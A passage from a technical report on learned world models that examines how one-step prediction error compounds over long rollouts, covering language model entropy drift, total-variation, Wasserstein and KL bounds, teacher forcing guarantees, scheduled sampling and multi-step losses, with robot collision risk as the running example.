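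The distances in the table depend on which states a model visits, not on their order, so they test only marginals. A model with the wrong dynamics can therefore pass, although failure is conclusive. Park and colleagues also trained a model with built-in noise on whole trajectories, using 614,400 points, and its distributions for the three coordinates matched the real ones well. When they removed the noise and changed the numerical solver, the model's largest exponent fell from 0.84 to −0.44. The learned dynamics apparently needed noise to look chaotic, although the real system has none.

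### Language models reading their own output

A language model has the form of a world model. The state is the text so far, and the prediction is a probability for each possible next word. The model generates text by repeatedly sampling a word and appending it, so every generated passage is a rollout.

A language model's log loss on real text is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave each word. The entropy of its forecasts is the log loss we would expect if each word were drawn from the model's own forecast. For a model that matched the language exactly, the two averages would be equal, both on real text and on text it had written itself. Exponentiating either one gives the number of equally likely words that would be just as hard to predict. For the log loss, this number is called perplexity.

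Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, made this comparison for OpenAI's GPT-2. Its perplexity on real text was 23.7. After it had generated 700 words, its exponentiated entropy was 61.2, so it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 61 equally likely words. The figure also rose for three other models: from 28.1 to 34.7, from 29.8 to 49.4, and from 58.3 to 93.1. Braverman and colleagues averaged over more than 500 passages for each model, sampled without the usual adjustments to improve the output. They had no access to GPT-2's validation data, so they used several *New York Times* articles instead.

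The entropy matches the log loss in the first few steps, when nearly all the input is still real text, and then rises. Comparing the two is a crude check of one-step calibration, since entropy is the log loss expected under the model's own predictions. So these models pass the check on real text but fail it on text they generated.

Braverman and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model writes perfect text, except that at each word it has a small chance of switching permanently to random words. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the fault raises perplexity on real text from 23.70 to only 23.72, but about half of the model's passages have turned to gibberish by word 700.

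Their remedy has a single parameter, α. It raises the model's probability for every complete passage to the power 1 + α, rescales the results to sum to 1, and sets α to the value with the lowest log loss on real text. At that value the corrected model's entropy equals its log loss, because the slope of the log loss with respect to α is proportional to the difference between them and is zero at the minimum. The log loss cannot get worse, since α = 0 leaves the original model unchanged.

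The exact rescaling can't be computed because it needs a sum over every possible passage. A practical version makes a word less likely if the model would be more uncertain about the word that follows. In a small recurrent network, this reversed almost 20 points of the figure's 35-point rise. Braverman and colleagues did not report results for a corrected GPT-2.

The same mathematics applies to any bounded statistic of a trajectory, including whether it contains a collision. For a yes-or-no event, the correction reweights the rollouts until the model's probability equals the frequency in the real data. An engineer would need enough real trajectories with collisions to measure that frequency, and could then use it without the model.

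Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found that later models still drift. They tested 19 base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 word pieces. Entropy again rose above the log loss as the output grew longer. Size helped little with prose. In the newer model families, a tenfold increase in size reduced calibration error by about a quarter on prose and about half on code.

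Cao and colleagues suggest that rare words cause the drift. A model has to give some probability to words that appeared only once in its training data, and when it samples one, it must continue from unfamiliar text. Prose has so many rare words that more training data keeps adding new ones, while code has fewer. Their simplified theory predicts the different rates of improvement fairly well, but three datasets are limited evidence for it.

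Chat assistants write long, coherent answers despite all this. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning reduces entropy but increases the log loss on human text, and that the largest tuned models now have too little entropy. Sampling at a lower temperature, which favours likely words, involves the same trade-off. A world-model builder could also make rollouts look better by suppressing unlikely next states, but this would be dangerous in a safety analysis because many accidents begin with such states.

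Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, seem to contradict this picture. They found that base models' longer outputs have less entropy per word piece than their shorter ones, while tuned models' entropy per word piece varies less with length. The two findings could both be true, because Cheng, Tian and Xu compared outputs of different lengths, whereas Cao and colleagues compared early and late positions and used human text as the reference.

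Tuning may also make a model predict its own text differently from other text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) tested an instruction-tuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters on answers to 20 prompts, some written by the model itself and some by four other models. Its predictions had clearly lower entropy on its own answers, while the base version showed almost no difference. Tests on recorded text can therefore misjudge how uncertain such a model will be in a rollout. Even if the entropy matched, the rollout could differ from real text in other statistics. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) finds that text from GPT-family models also differs from human text in how sequences recur over long distances.

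The newest models that Cao and colleagues tested date from 2024, and today's best models may drift less.

### Choosing a model by its one-step error

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) provides evidence against choosing the version of a world model with the lowest one-step error, as developers often do. The evidence comes from a reproduction of LeWorldModel, which compresses each video frame into a list of 192 numbers and predicts the list for a later frame. In the test environment, a dot moves between two rooms joined by a door, and nothing is random. A planner tries hundreds of action sequences in the model and carries out the one the model predicts will end nearest the goal.

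Singh compared three trained versions, two from the reproduction and one released by LeWorldModel's developers. In the table, an error of 1 matches the error of predicting that nothing moves. Each percentage is the share of 50 episodes in which the dot reached its goal.

| One-step error | Goal 25 frames ahead | Goal 100 frames ahead, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 frames ahead, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
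| 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| (random actions) | 18% | 0% | 2% |

For near goals, success rose with accuracy, although the differences were not statistically significant. For distant goals, the least accurate version did far better than the other two. With 50 steps allowed, the two more accurate versions finished farther from the goal on average than random actions did. Singh concludes that choosing by one-step error would have selected the worst of the three versions, but by these figures it would have selected the second best, which was still far behind the best.

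The cause is unclear because the comparison covers only three versions, and the least accurate one takes a single frame as input while the others take three. Input length could therefore explain the result. The distant goals are also unusual, because nearly all of them come from recordings in which the original controller ran out of time before reaching its own target.

Each plan consists of five predictions that cover five frames each, so the rollouts are 25 frames long however far away the goal is. The result is therefore also not evidence of compounding error over 100 frames. Singh guesses that sharper predictions lead the planner to choose near-maximal actions and overshoot, but this has not been tested.

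A side experiment gives cleaner evidence. One layer of the network stores running averages for rescaling its inputs, and Singh recalculated them for one version without changing any trained weight. The one-step loss changed by less than 2%, but the outcome changed in 7 of 50 planning episodes. Two models with nearly the same one-step loss can behave differently in use, so developers should compare candidates on the task and horizon they care about.

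None of this is evidence about calibration, because LeWorldModel makes a single prediction without probabilities, in a world with no randomness. The planner also picks actions that score well in the model, so its success depends on the model's errors along the routes it chooses. A model that is bad for planning could still give good risk estimates for a fixed policy.

### One long jump or many short steps

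If long rollouts go wrong because a model takes its own predictions as inputs, it could do so less often by predicting further ahead at each step. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), by researchers at Meta and several universities, describes two models that share one compressed representation of video from robot arms. The fine model predicts the next frame. The coarse model takes a summary of a series of actions and predicts in one step the state at the end of the series, up to four seconds later.

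On recordings the models had not seen, the fine model was more accurate up to one second ahead, and the coarse model was more accurate from 1.5 seconds on. The fine model takes up to 16 steps to cover two seconds, so the coarse model became more accurate after roughly 8 to 12 fine steps. That is early, considering that the fine model's training already penalised errors several steps ahead.

Using the two models together also improved planning. When the task was to push a T-shaped block, the success rate for goals 75 steps away rose from 17% with a fine model alone to 61% with both. Only part of this gain comes from better prediction, because the coarse model also greatly reduces the number of action sequences the planner has to search.

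The crossover concerns the average error of a single prediction. A jump has a serious drawback for path events, because the coarse model predicts where the arm will be in two seconds but not what it will hit on the way. In the hidden-drift example, a model trained to predict the cart's displacement over 100 steps in one jump would get the standard deviation right, at 31.6, but would give no probability that the cart moves more than 30 units from its start along the way.

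Chaining two of these jumps would also bring back the old error, because the model would draw a new drift for the second jump. The standard deviation after 200 steps would be 45 in the model and 62 in reality. Developers could fix the first problem by making the model predict the largest displacement during the jump as well as the final position, but the error from chaining would remain.

### Where one-step accuracy was enough

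Some one-step models stay good over long rollouts. For three of the tent maps that Park and colleagues tested, training on next states alone gave a Lyapunov exponent within about 1% of the true one, closer than derivative matching did. A likely reason is that a tent map has only one dimension and its data fill the whole interval, so the training examples cover everywhere the rollouts can go. The Lorenz attractor is nearly a surface in three-dimensional space, so data on it contain little information about what happens just off it. Coverage cannot be the whole explanation, however, because adding data from off the attractor did not fix the Lorenz networks' statistics.

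Stable systems, like those in the experiments by Lambert and colleagues, are the clearest case, because old errors decay as fast as the model adds new ones. Some parts of a warehouse robot behave this way, such as a motor that returns to its set speed after a disturbance. The robot's position does not, because nothing pulls the robot back to where it would have been. This matters for predicting collisions, which depend on position.

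Weather is harder to explain, because the atmosphere is chaotic. The model in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* advances in six-hour steps, yet it makes skilful ensemble forecasts up to 15 days ahead, including of tropical cyclone tracks. Its input describes most of the atmosphere's large-scale state, so little of that state is hidden. Chaos also makes the model's own errors matter less in long forecasts. After two weeks, small errors in the measured starting state have grown so much that even a perfect forecast would be nearly as wide as the long-run distribution of weather for the season, and the model's errors add little to that spread. The model still has to get the long-run distribution right, which the Lorenz networks trained only on next states failed to do. Developers also often train weather models on several steps at once, so one-step accuracy may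 not fully explain the models' skill.

A fifteen-day forecast is also only 60 steps long, and forecasters restart from fresh observations several times a day. Restarting doesn't help an engineer who needs a risk estimate for the next thousand steps.

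## How much one-step error a horizon can bear

In experiments on learned models, good one-step forecasts sometimes give good long rollouts and sometimes don't. These experiments don't show how small the one-step error must be for a given horizon. Several theorems do, but their numbers are very different because the theorems measure one-step error in different ways. The theorems also differ in where the error has to be small, and that condition is often the harder one to check in practice.

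### Running the model and the real system side by side

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any single event. Suppose that at every state the model's next-state distribution is within ε of the real one by this measure, and that the policy and starting distribution are the same. Then for every event that depends on the first k steps, the model's probability differs from the real one by at most

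1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

which is never more than kε.

We can prove this with a coupling argument, in which we simulate the model and the real system side by side from the same starting state. While the two are in the same state, the area under both of their next-state distributions is at least 1 − ε. With probability equal to that area, we draw one state from the overlap and use it for both simulations. Otherwise, we draw the two next states separately, from the parts of the distributions that don't overlap. Each simulation taken alone still follows its own distribution exactly, but the two stay together for all k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ. If they stay together, an event in those steps happens in both or in neither. The event's probabilities under the model and the real system therefore differ by no more than the chance that the simulations separate, which is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

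Bian and Abate (2017) proved the bound in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* and showed that no smaller one holds for every pair of systems. For example, if a real robot hits something with probability ε at every step and collisions never happen in the model, the one-step distributions differ by ε. The real chance of a collision within k steps is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, and the model's is zero. If ε is 0.001, the difference is 9.5 percentage points after 100 steps and 63 points after 1,000. To keep the difference within one point over 1,000 steps, ε can be at most about 0.00001.

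Checking for an error that small takes a lot of data. A tester who watches for collisions needs about 300,000 collision-free steps, or 300 runs of 1,000 steps, to be 95% confident that the collision rate is below 0.00001 per step. But 300 collision-free runs also show directly, with the same confidence, that fewer than 1% of runs contain a collision, so working through single steps saves no data. The theorem also requires the error to be below ε at every state, while 300,000 steps of ordinary driving only measure the average error.

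The proof still works if we replace kε with the sum of the average errors at the states the real system visits at each step, because the simulations can only separate at a state the real system has reached. But this sum still gives no useful bound for the false-pull model, whose one-step error grows with the distance from zero. Its average errors add up to about 17 over 400 steps, and a probability is always at most 1.

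A model and the real system seldom have the same states. If the model rounds positions to a grid, for example, comparing the two distributions directly makes no sense. Bian and Abate therefore proved the bound for a looser kind of match called approximate bisimulation. They label each state with the facts that matter to the requirement, such as "in collision". A relation between states is an ε-bisimulation if related states have the same labels and, whenever one moves into any set A with probability p, the other moves into states related to A with probability at least p − ε. The same bound then holds for every event over k steps that depends only on the labels.

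As a test, Bian and Abate replaced continuous humidity in a small weather model with 1,000 discrete levels and computed the chance of two rainy days in a row within three days. Their bound on the error was 0.003, and the actual error was 0.0004.

A slightly weaker definition, which other researchers have used, compares only the probabilities of moving into whole groups of linked states, and it can fail completely. Bian and Abate built a long row of states in which each behaves almost like its neighbours, but the first always moves to the goal and the last never does. Because neighbours are linked, the whole row counts as one group. Two starting states that lead to opposite ends of the row therefore pass the comparison, although their probabilities of reaching the goal within two steps are 1 and 0. A tester who sorts states into coarse bins and compares only the moves between bins can make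 the same mistake.

### Tasks that end

Only the steps before the event is settled matter. If the simulations separate after a robot has docked safely, that can't change whether the delivery was free of collisions. The chance that they separate before the event is settled is therefore at most ε times the expected number of steps until then. If deliveries last 50 steps on average, an ε of 0.001 can shift the probability of a collision by at most 5 percentage points, even if a few deliveries last a thousand steps.

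Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, bound the difference in the probability of reaching a goal with no time limit. The bound is ε times the expected number of steps until the system reaches either the goal or a state from which the goal is unreachable. All states that can't reach the goal must share a label that no other state has, so that the relation can't match them with states that can. Without this condition, the bound fails badly. For example, a state that moves to the goal with probability ε at every step eventually reaches it with probability 1, while a state that stays put never does, even though their one-step distributions differ by only ε.

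Spork and colleagues credit the finite-horizon bound to Bian and Abate and the expected-steps bound to Haesaert and co-authors, and they give an example that attains the expected-steps bound exactly. Haesaert and Soudjani (2018), in *Robust Dynamic Programming for Temporal Logic Control of Stochastic Systems*, use the idea to calculate a lower bound on the real probability of success. They work backwards from the goal, as in the recursion for "until" events, but subtract the one-step error at every pass and never let a probability fall below zero.

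None of this helps with "no collision in the next thousand steps" for a robot that patrols without stopping. That event stays undecided until the robot collides or the thousand steps are over, so if collisions are rare, the expected number of steps needed to decide it is nearly 1,000.

A finite horizon can still be a sensible choice. Bartoletti, Murgia and Zunino (2023), in *Sound Approximate and Asymptotic Probabilistic Bisimulations for PCTL*, compare an ideal padlock that nobody can open with a real one that a thief can open by guessing the combination. The thief always succeeds given unlimited guesses, so the two padlocks are completely different over an infinite horizon. They are nearly equivalent for a limited number of guesses, which is all a buyer needs. Bartoletti and colleagues prove that requirements written in probabilistic computation tree logic carry over from one system to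 the other with an extra error proportional to the number of steps times the one-step error. This includes nested requirements, such as "the robot always has at least a 99% chance of reaching its dock".

### Errors measured as distances

When there is little noise, total variation distance can be large even if the model's error is small. If the real robot always stops 2.000 metres along an aisle and the model always predicts 2.001, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. The coupling bound is then useless, although the model is very accurate. For this reason, *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) recommends Wasserstein distance, which is one millimetre in this example.

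Let Δ be the largest Wasserstein distance between the model's forecast and the real next-state distribution, over all states and actions. Let K be the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two distributions of states. Asadi and colleagues prove that after n steps the distance between the model's distribution and the real one is at most

Δ × (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

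This extends the noise-free argument for compounding errors to random systems. The proof compares the model's and the real system's n-step distributions with that of a hybrid, in which the real system runs for n − 1 steps and the model makes the last one. The model and the hybrid both end with a model step, so the distance between their distributions is at most K times the distance between the model's and the real system's distributions at step n − 1. The hybrid and the real system differ only in the last step, which adds at most Δ. The hybrid can also run the model for n − 1 steps and the real system for the last one, so K can be the smaller of the model's constant and the real system's.

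Over 100 steps, the bound multiplies the one-step error by about 20 if K is 0.95, by 100 if K is 1, and by 2,610 if K is 1.05. For an error of one millimetre per step, the bound is about two centimetres, ten centimetres or 2.6 metres, respectively. The bound is exact for deterministic linear models.

The theorem assumes a fixed sequence of actions. If the robot reacts to what it sees, the constant must cover the robot and its policy together, and it can be much larger. For example, if the policy brakes whenever a person is within two metres, a difference of a millimetre can determine whether the robot stops or drives on.

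The theorem also concerns the state at a single step, and a model can get the distribution at every step right and still give wrong probabilities for events that depend on several steps. The proof extends to whole trajectories. If we pair the next states of the model and the real system as closely as possible at each step, the average gap stays within the same bound. But the average gap can be two centimetres even if the gap is two metres in one trajectory out of a hundred.

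Haesaert and Soudjani handle this by allowing errors in both distance and probability. Suppose we can pair the simulations so that the robot's positions stay within ten centimetres of each other, except that at each step the pairing fails with probability at most 0.00001. Then the real probability of coming within 0.5 metres of a person in 1,000 steps is at most the model's probability of coming within 0.6 metres, plus one percentage point. In general, we widen the unsafe event by the distance error and then apply the coupling bound to the failures. *Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations* (Haesaert, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate, 2016) introduced this trade-off. A wider margin makes the pairing fail less often but makes the widened event more likely. In a narrow aisle where the robot often passes people at 0.55 metres, even a ten-centimetre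 margin could be too wide, because it would count those passes as unsafe.

All these pairings are between two written-down systems, usually a detailed model and a simplified one. A developer who pairs a learned model with a real warehouse has to estimate or assume the one-step errors.

Some papers give error bounds that grow with the square of the horizon, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes as a major issue in model learning. The growth is quadratic because the predicted quantity is a total reward. In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) prove a bound for deterministic systems in which the error at step h of an H-step horizon counts H − h times, once for each later step whose reward it can affect. But when the predicted quantity is the probability that an event ever happens on a path, each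 step's error counts only once. With an ε of 0.001, the probability of ever entering an unsafe region within 100 steps can be wrong by up to 9.5 points, and the expected number of steps spent there by up to 4.9. Doubling the horizon roughly doubles the first error and roughly quadruples the second.

### Adding up errors along real trajectories

KL divergence is the expected logarithm of the ratio between the true probability and the predicted one, measured in nats. Unlike the other two measures, it gives an exact formula for the error over a trajectory. The probability of a trajectory is a product of one-step terms, so the logarithm of the ratio between the real and the modelled probability is a sum over steps. The terms for the policy and the starting distribution are the same on both sides and cancel. Averaging over real trajectories gives the chain rule:

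KL of the trajectory distributions = Σₜ E[ KL(real next state given the whole history ‖ model's forecast) ]

Every forecast on the right-hand side starts from real data, as in a one-step test, and no simulated state appears there. But each forecast is compared with the best possible forecast from the full history.

In the hidden-drift example, the model's forecast always has variance 1.09. Someone who had watched the cart for n steps could forecast the next change in position with variance 1 + 1/(n + 11.1). The average KL divergence at that step is half the logarithm of the ratio of the two variances. It is zero at the first step, when there is no history to learn from, and 0.039 nats at the hundredth. The sum over 100 steps is 3.2 nats.

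In the false-pull example, the forecast at state x is off by 0.01x and the noise has variance 1, so the one-step KL divergence is (0.01x)²/2. The average of x² after t steps is t, so the total over 400 steps is 0.00005 × (0 + 1 + … + 399), or 4.0 nats.

Pinsker's inequality converts these totals into limits on the error in probabilities. The probability of any event can differ between the two distributions by at most √(KL/2). For both examples this limit is more than 1, so it guarantees nothing, and both models are in fact badly wrong. To guarantee a difference of at most one percentage point, the total must be at most 0.0002 nats.

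The table gives the largest one-step errors for which the bounds guarantee a given tolerance. The last column converts the KL limit into the amount by which the mean of every forecast could be off, in standard deviations of the noise, if the noise is normal and the model is otherwise right.

| Tolerance for any path event | Steps | Total variation per step | KL per step (nats) | Off-centre by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
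| 10 points | 100 | 0.001 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.02 |
| 10 points | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.006 |
| 1 point | 100 | 0.0001 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.002 |
| 1 point | 1,000 | 0.00001 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0006 |
| 1 point | 10,000 | 0.000001 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 points | 1,000 | 0.000001 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00006 |

Which bound is better depends on the kind of error. Suppose every forecast is off-centre by 0.0006 standard deviations for 1,000 steps. The coupling bound allows a difference of about 20 percentage points, Pinsker's inequality allows one, and the largest actual difference is 0.8. Small shifts are hard to tell apart from noise, and the evidence for them grows only with the square root of the number of steps. The coupling bound is better for a model that leaves out collisions altogether. It is exact, while Pinsker's inequality gives no useful limit because the KL divergence is infinite when a model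 gives zero probability to something that happens.

The chain rule also explains how the hidden-drift model can pass every calibration test. A PIT histogram pools forecasts made after many different histories. The model's forecasts are exactly right across all carts at a given position, but they are off-centre for carts that have drifted right for 50 steps, and the chain rule adds up these errors. One-step accuracy on real data therefore controls the trajectory distribution provided that the forecasts are accurate given the whole history, and not just calibrated on average.

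A tester can measure a model's log loss from the data, but not its KL divergence. The log loss is the KL divergence plus the unavoidable randomness of the real system, and nobody knows how large that randomness is. The hidden-drift model has an average log loss of 1.462 nats per step and the best possible forecaster has 1.430, but a tester who knows only the first figure can't tell that a lower loss is achievable.

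Comparing the model with a rival that uses more history can reveal part of the gap. If the rival's log loss on real trajectories is lower by 0.02 nats per step, the model's trajectory KL over 100 steps is at least 2 nats. If no rival does better, the model may be good, or the rivals may share its errors. The data have to come from the policy and starting distribution of interest, because the formula averages over those trajectories.

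### What next-step training can guarantee

The one-step log losses along a trajectory sum to its negative log-probability, so minimising them on recorded trajectories fits the trajectory distribution by maximum likelihood. This is teacher forcing, in which the model trains on one-step targets with the real previous states as input. If the model class contains the true trajectory distribution, teacher forcing has a surprisingly strong guarantee.

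Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved it for imitation learning, where a network learns to copy an expert's actions. Their theorem is about policies with the dynamics held fixed. But the trajectory probability is a product of policy terms and transition terms, so the same maximum-likelihood argument works when the transitions are the unknown part. Suppose there are M candidate models, one of them exactly right, and n independent recorded trajectories. With probability at least 1 − η, the fitted model satisfies

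squared Hellinger distance ≤ 2 ln(M/η) / n

The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions over whole trajectories is the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of their probabilities. The total variation distance is never larger than the square root of this sum. With a million candidate models, about 3,400 trajectories are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the probability of every path event is accurate to within 10 percentage points. Accuracy to within one point takes about 340,000.

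The horizon doesn't appear in the formula. The guarantee can hold for trajectories of 1,000 steps as well as for those of 100. The fitted model has ten times as many chances to go wrong, but the longer recording also contains more evidence against wrong models. This depends on using the same transition rule at every step. If the developer fits a separate rule for each step number, the number of candidates multiplies with every step, so ln M grows in proportion to the horizon.

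Foster and colleagues tested the prediction with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. They trained networks to copy expert controllers over various horizons and rescaled the rewards to make the results comparable. The gap between the networks' performance and the experts' did not grow with the horizon, and in the Atari game it shrank slightly. A simplified experiment on text generation gave broadly similar but less clear-cut results. These experiments measured average reward, which is much easier to get right than the probability of a rare failure.

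The guarantee is also weaker for large networks than the example suggests. For simple models with d adjustable parameters, the bound is roughly d/n, where n is the number of trajectories, so a network with a million parameters would need well over a million trajectories before the bound was informative. Networks often do better than such bounds guarantee, but testing is needed to show that a particular network does.

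The larger problem is the assumption that one candidate is exactly right. The hidden-drift model violates it, since no rule based only on the current position describes the real cart. Statisticians call such a model class misspecified. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that the error can then depend on the horizon H again. Even if the class contains a model whose squared Hellinger distance from the truth is only ε², training on the log loss can select one whose squared distance is of order ε²H, up to the maximum possible.

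In a made-up example, a robot makes runs of 1,000 steps, and in one run out of 1,000 a wheel is jammed from the start. Model A is exactly right for normal runs but forecasts jammed ones badly, which adds 1 nat of log loss per step in those runs, or 1 nat per run on average. Model B covers both kinds of run, but all its forecasts are off-centre by 0.04 standard deviations, which adds 0.8 nats per run. Training therefore selects B, which has the lower log loss. Yet A's probability for any path event is within 0.1 percentage points of the truth, while B's can be wrong by 47. Log loss has no upper limit, so a few terrible runs can outweigh a small error in every run.

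Rohatgi and colleagues also show that the damage is limited if the model never gives an outcome too little probability. If no outcome is more than W times as likely in reality as under the model, the squared distance grows by at most a factor of about H log W, apart from a term for the chance of unlucky data. A developer can enforce a limit on W by mixing a little broad noise into every forecast, though the noise will cause some strange transitions in a rollout.

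Changing the loss function doesn't remove the factor of H in general. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every method that minimises a sum of per-step losses incurs a factor of order H on some problem, however much data it has. Their proof uses an artificial case, with a separate rule for each step and a best model whose squared distance from the truth is 2⁻ᴴ. At 100 steps that distance is about 10⁻³⁰, which is still negligible when multiplied by 100. The theorem rules out a better universal guarantee, but it doesn't show that every next-step loss does serious harm on realistic problems. The result for the ordinary log loss is more worrying because it also applies to errors of ordinary size.

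The ρ-estimator, a method from statistics, fits models differently and avoids the factor. It compares candidates in pairs by taking the ratio of the probabilities they assign to each whole trajectory, and passes that ratio through a function that stays between −1 and 1. One jammed run can then count for no more than any other run, and with enough data the method would select model A. It is impractical for training a large network, since it has to search for the strongest alternative to every candidate. With a short list of trained models it takes little computation, because the developer can compare every pair. Rohatgi and colleagues use it this way, to choose among models trained on separate parts of the data.

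### Rare events

In the wheel example, an error of only 0.1 points could make model A badly underestimate the risk of collision. If a jammed wheel usually ends in a collision, runs with a jammed wheel could account for nearly all collisions, and model A might put the probability of collision at 1 in 100,000 when it is really close to 1 in 1,000.

Total variation bounds have this weakness because they are additive. They limit the difference between two probabilities, but the whole difference can fall on the one event that matters. A tolerance of one percentage point therefore weakened the verifier's collision bound from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. Reducing the tolerance to 1 in 100,000 over 1,000 steps would require a one-step total variation error of about 1 in 100 million at every state.

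KL divergence and Hellinger distance give somewhat tighter bounds than their conversions into total variation suggest. For any single event, the KL divergence between the real and modelled probabilities is at most the divergence between the distributions of whole trajectories. If that total is 0.0002 nats, Pinsker's inequality limits the error in the event's probability to one percentage point. Solving directly for an event with a modelled probability of 1 in 100,000 shows that the real probability is at most about 12 in 100,000. This bound is much tighter, but the model could still understate the risk by a factor of 12, and the bound requires a KL divergence of no more than 2 × 10⁻⁷ nats per step over 1,000 steps.

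The same approach shows how much data the learning guarantee needs. If the fitted model gives an event practically no probability, the real probability can be as large as the squared Hellinger distance, which is 34/n in the example with a million candidates. Getting this below 1 in 100,000 takes about 3.4 million trajectories, whereas counting failures directly would take about 300,000 runs with no failures.

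Bounding the ratio between the real and modelled probabilities would be more useful. If the real probability of every next state is at most 1 + c times the modelled one, then the real probability of any path event over H steps is at most (1 + c)ᴴ times the modelled one. To keep this factor below 2 over 1,000 steps, c has to be less than 0.0007 for every next state, including the most unlikely ones. Even a tiny shift in a normal forecast breaks this condition, because the ratio between a normal curve and a shifted copy of it grows without limit in one tail. A model with wide enough tails could keep c at 0.1, but the factor over 1,000 steps would then be about 10⁴¹.

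## Training a model for more than the next step

Next-step training has strong guarantees when one of the candidate models is exactly right, but engineers rarely have such a model. They have therefore devised training objectives that cover more than the next step. Several of these make long rollouts more accurate on average, but some also teach a stochastic model the wrong probabilities, which is a serious problem for anyone estimating the probability of a path event.

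### Teacher forcing with enough history

Teacher forcing with log loss works as follows:

1. Take a recorded trajectory.
2. At each step, input the recorded history and compute the model's forecast of the next state.
3. Take minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the recorded next state, and add these up over the trajectory.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the total, and repeat with other trajectories.

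One-step training takes all its inputs from the recording, so a computer can process the steps of a trajectory in parallel. The objective is consistent: with enough data, it finds the real system if the model class contains it. The main drawback is that training never includes the slightly wrong states that the model will produce in a rollout. If the class doesn't contain the real system, the error can also grow as the rollout gets longer.

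Giving the model a longer history is often the easiest improvement. Log loss per trajectory is a better measure of the benefit than log loss per step, because the gain per step can look negligible. In the hidden-drift example, using the full history lowers the loss by only 0.032 nats per step, but over 100 steps the better model typically assigns a real trajectory about 25 times as much probability.

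### Training on the model's own outputs

If a model will work from its own predictions, we could include those predictions among its training inputs. Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell introduced a method for this, Data as Demonstrator, in 2015. A developer trains a one-step model, rolls it out alongside each recorded trajectory, and pairs each simulated state with the recorded state from the next time step. The developer then adds these pairs to the training data, retrains the model and repeats the process. For example, if a simulated robot has drifted two centimetres to the left of its recorded path, the new pair trains the model to predict a return to that path.

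This makes sense when the system has no randomness, but it can make a stochastic model much worse. Suppose the real state is the random walk from the false-pull example, and the model is already perfect. A sampled rollout starts from zero like the recording but draws its own noise, so the simulated position at a later step is unrelated to the recorded one. The next state is therefore close to the current one in only half of the enlarged data set, and in the rest the current state carries no information about the next. After one round of retraining with 400-step episodes, the best-fitting multiplier is 0.5 and the best-fitting noise has a standard deviation of about 12, when the correct values are both 1.

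Rolling out the average forecast instead of random samples would leave the multiplier at 1. But the simulated state would stay at zero while the recorded state moved away from it, and the fitted noise would have a standard deviation of about 10.

Scheduled sampling mixes real and simulated inputs within one trajectory. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, developed it for networks that generate text. At each step, the network gets the real previous word as input with probability ε, and otherwise gets a word sampled from its own forecast. Either way, the loss is the negative log of the probability the network gives the real next word. Training starts with ε near 1 and gradually lowers it.

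The method improved image captions, raising their score on a standard measure of overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6. Bengio and colleagues won a captioning competition with it in 2015. Networks trained only on their own words scored just 11.2. Substituting random words for the network's own gave 29.2, so part of the benefit may come simply from training on imperfect inputs. The method also prevents parallel processing because each input depends on the ones before it, as *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) points out.

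*How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) showed that scheduled sampling is inconsistent. Even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, its objective favours a wrong model over the right one. The valley where whole weeks are wet or dry illustrates why. The first two days of a week are both wet with probability 30% and both dry otherwise. We assume ε is one half.

- When the model gets the real first day as input, the second day always matches it.
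- When the model gets its own sample as input, that sample is unrelated to the real week, so the second day is wet 30% of the time whatever the sample was.

The forecast with the lowest loss is the average of the two cases. It gives a 65% chance of rain after a wet day and 15% after a dry day, when the right answers are 100% and 0%. Both days are then wet in 19.5% of rollouts instead of 30%. Each day is still wet 30% of the time, so checking only the marginals would not reveal the error.

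Huszár proves that the optimum lies between the true joint distribution and one in which the steps are independent. As ε falls to zero, the optimum reaches the independent distribution. The usual schedule lowers ε during training, so it moves the optimum away from the true distribution. Huszár guesses that the method did well at captioning partly because training stopped before it converged. Captioning also requires only a good caption, whereas a risk estimate requires each possible future to occur with the right frequency.

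The objection depends on randomness. In a deterministic system, a correct model's simulated states are identical to the recorded ones, so the correct model remains the best.

### Penalising errors several steps ahead

In the methods above, simulated states are fixed inputs, and training can adjust only the step that follows them. A multi-step loss adjusts the whole chain. Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics*, start from a recorded state and run the model on its own predictions for h steps, using the recorded actions. They then minimise a weighted sum of the squared errors:

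loss = α₁ × (error at step 1)² + α₂ × (error at step 2)² + … + αₕ × (error at step h)²

The gradient passes back through every prediction, so training can correct an early mistake because of the damage it does later.

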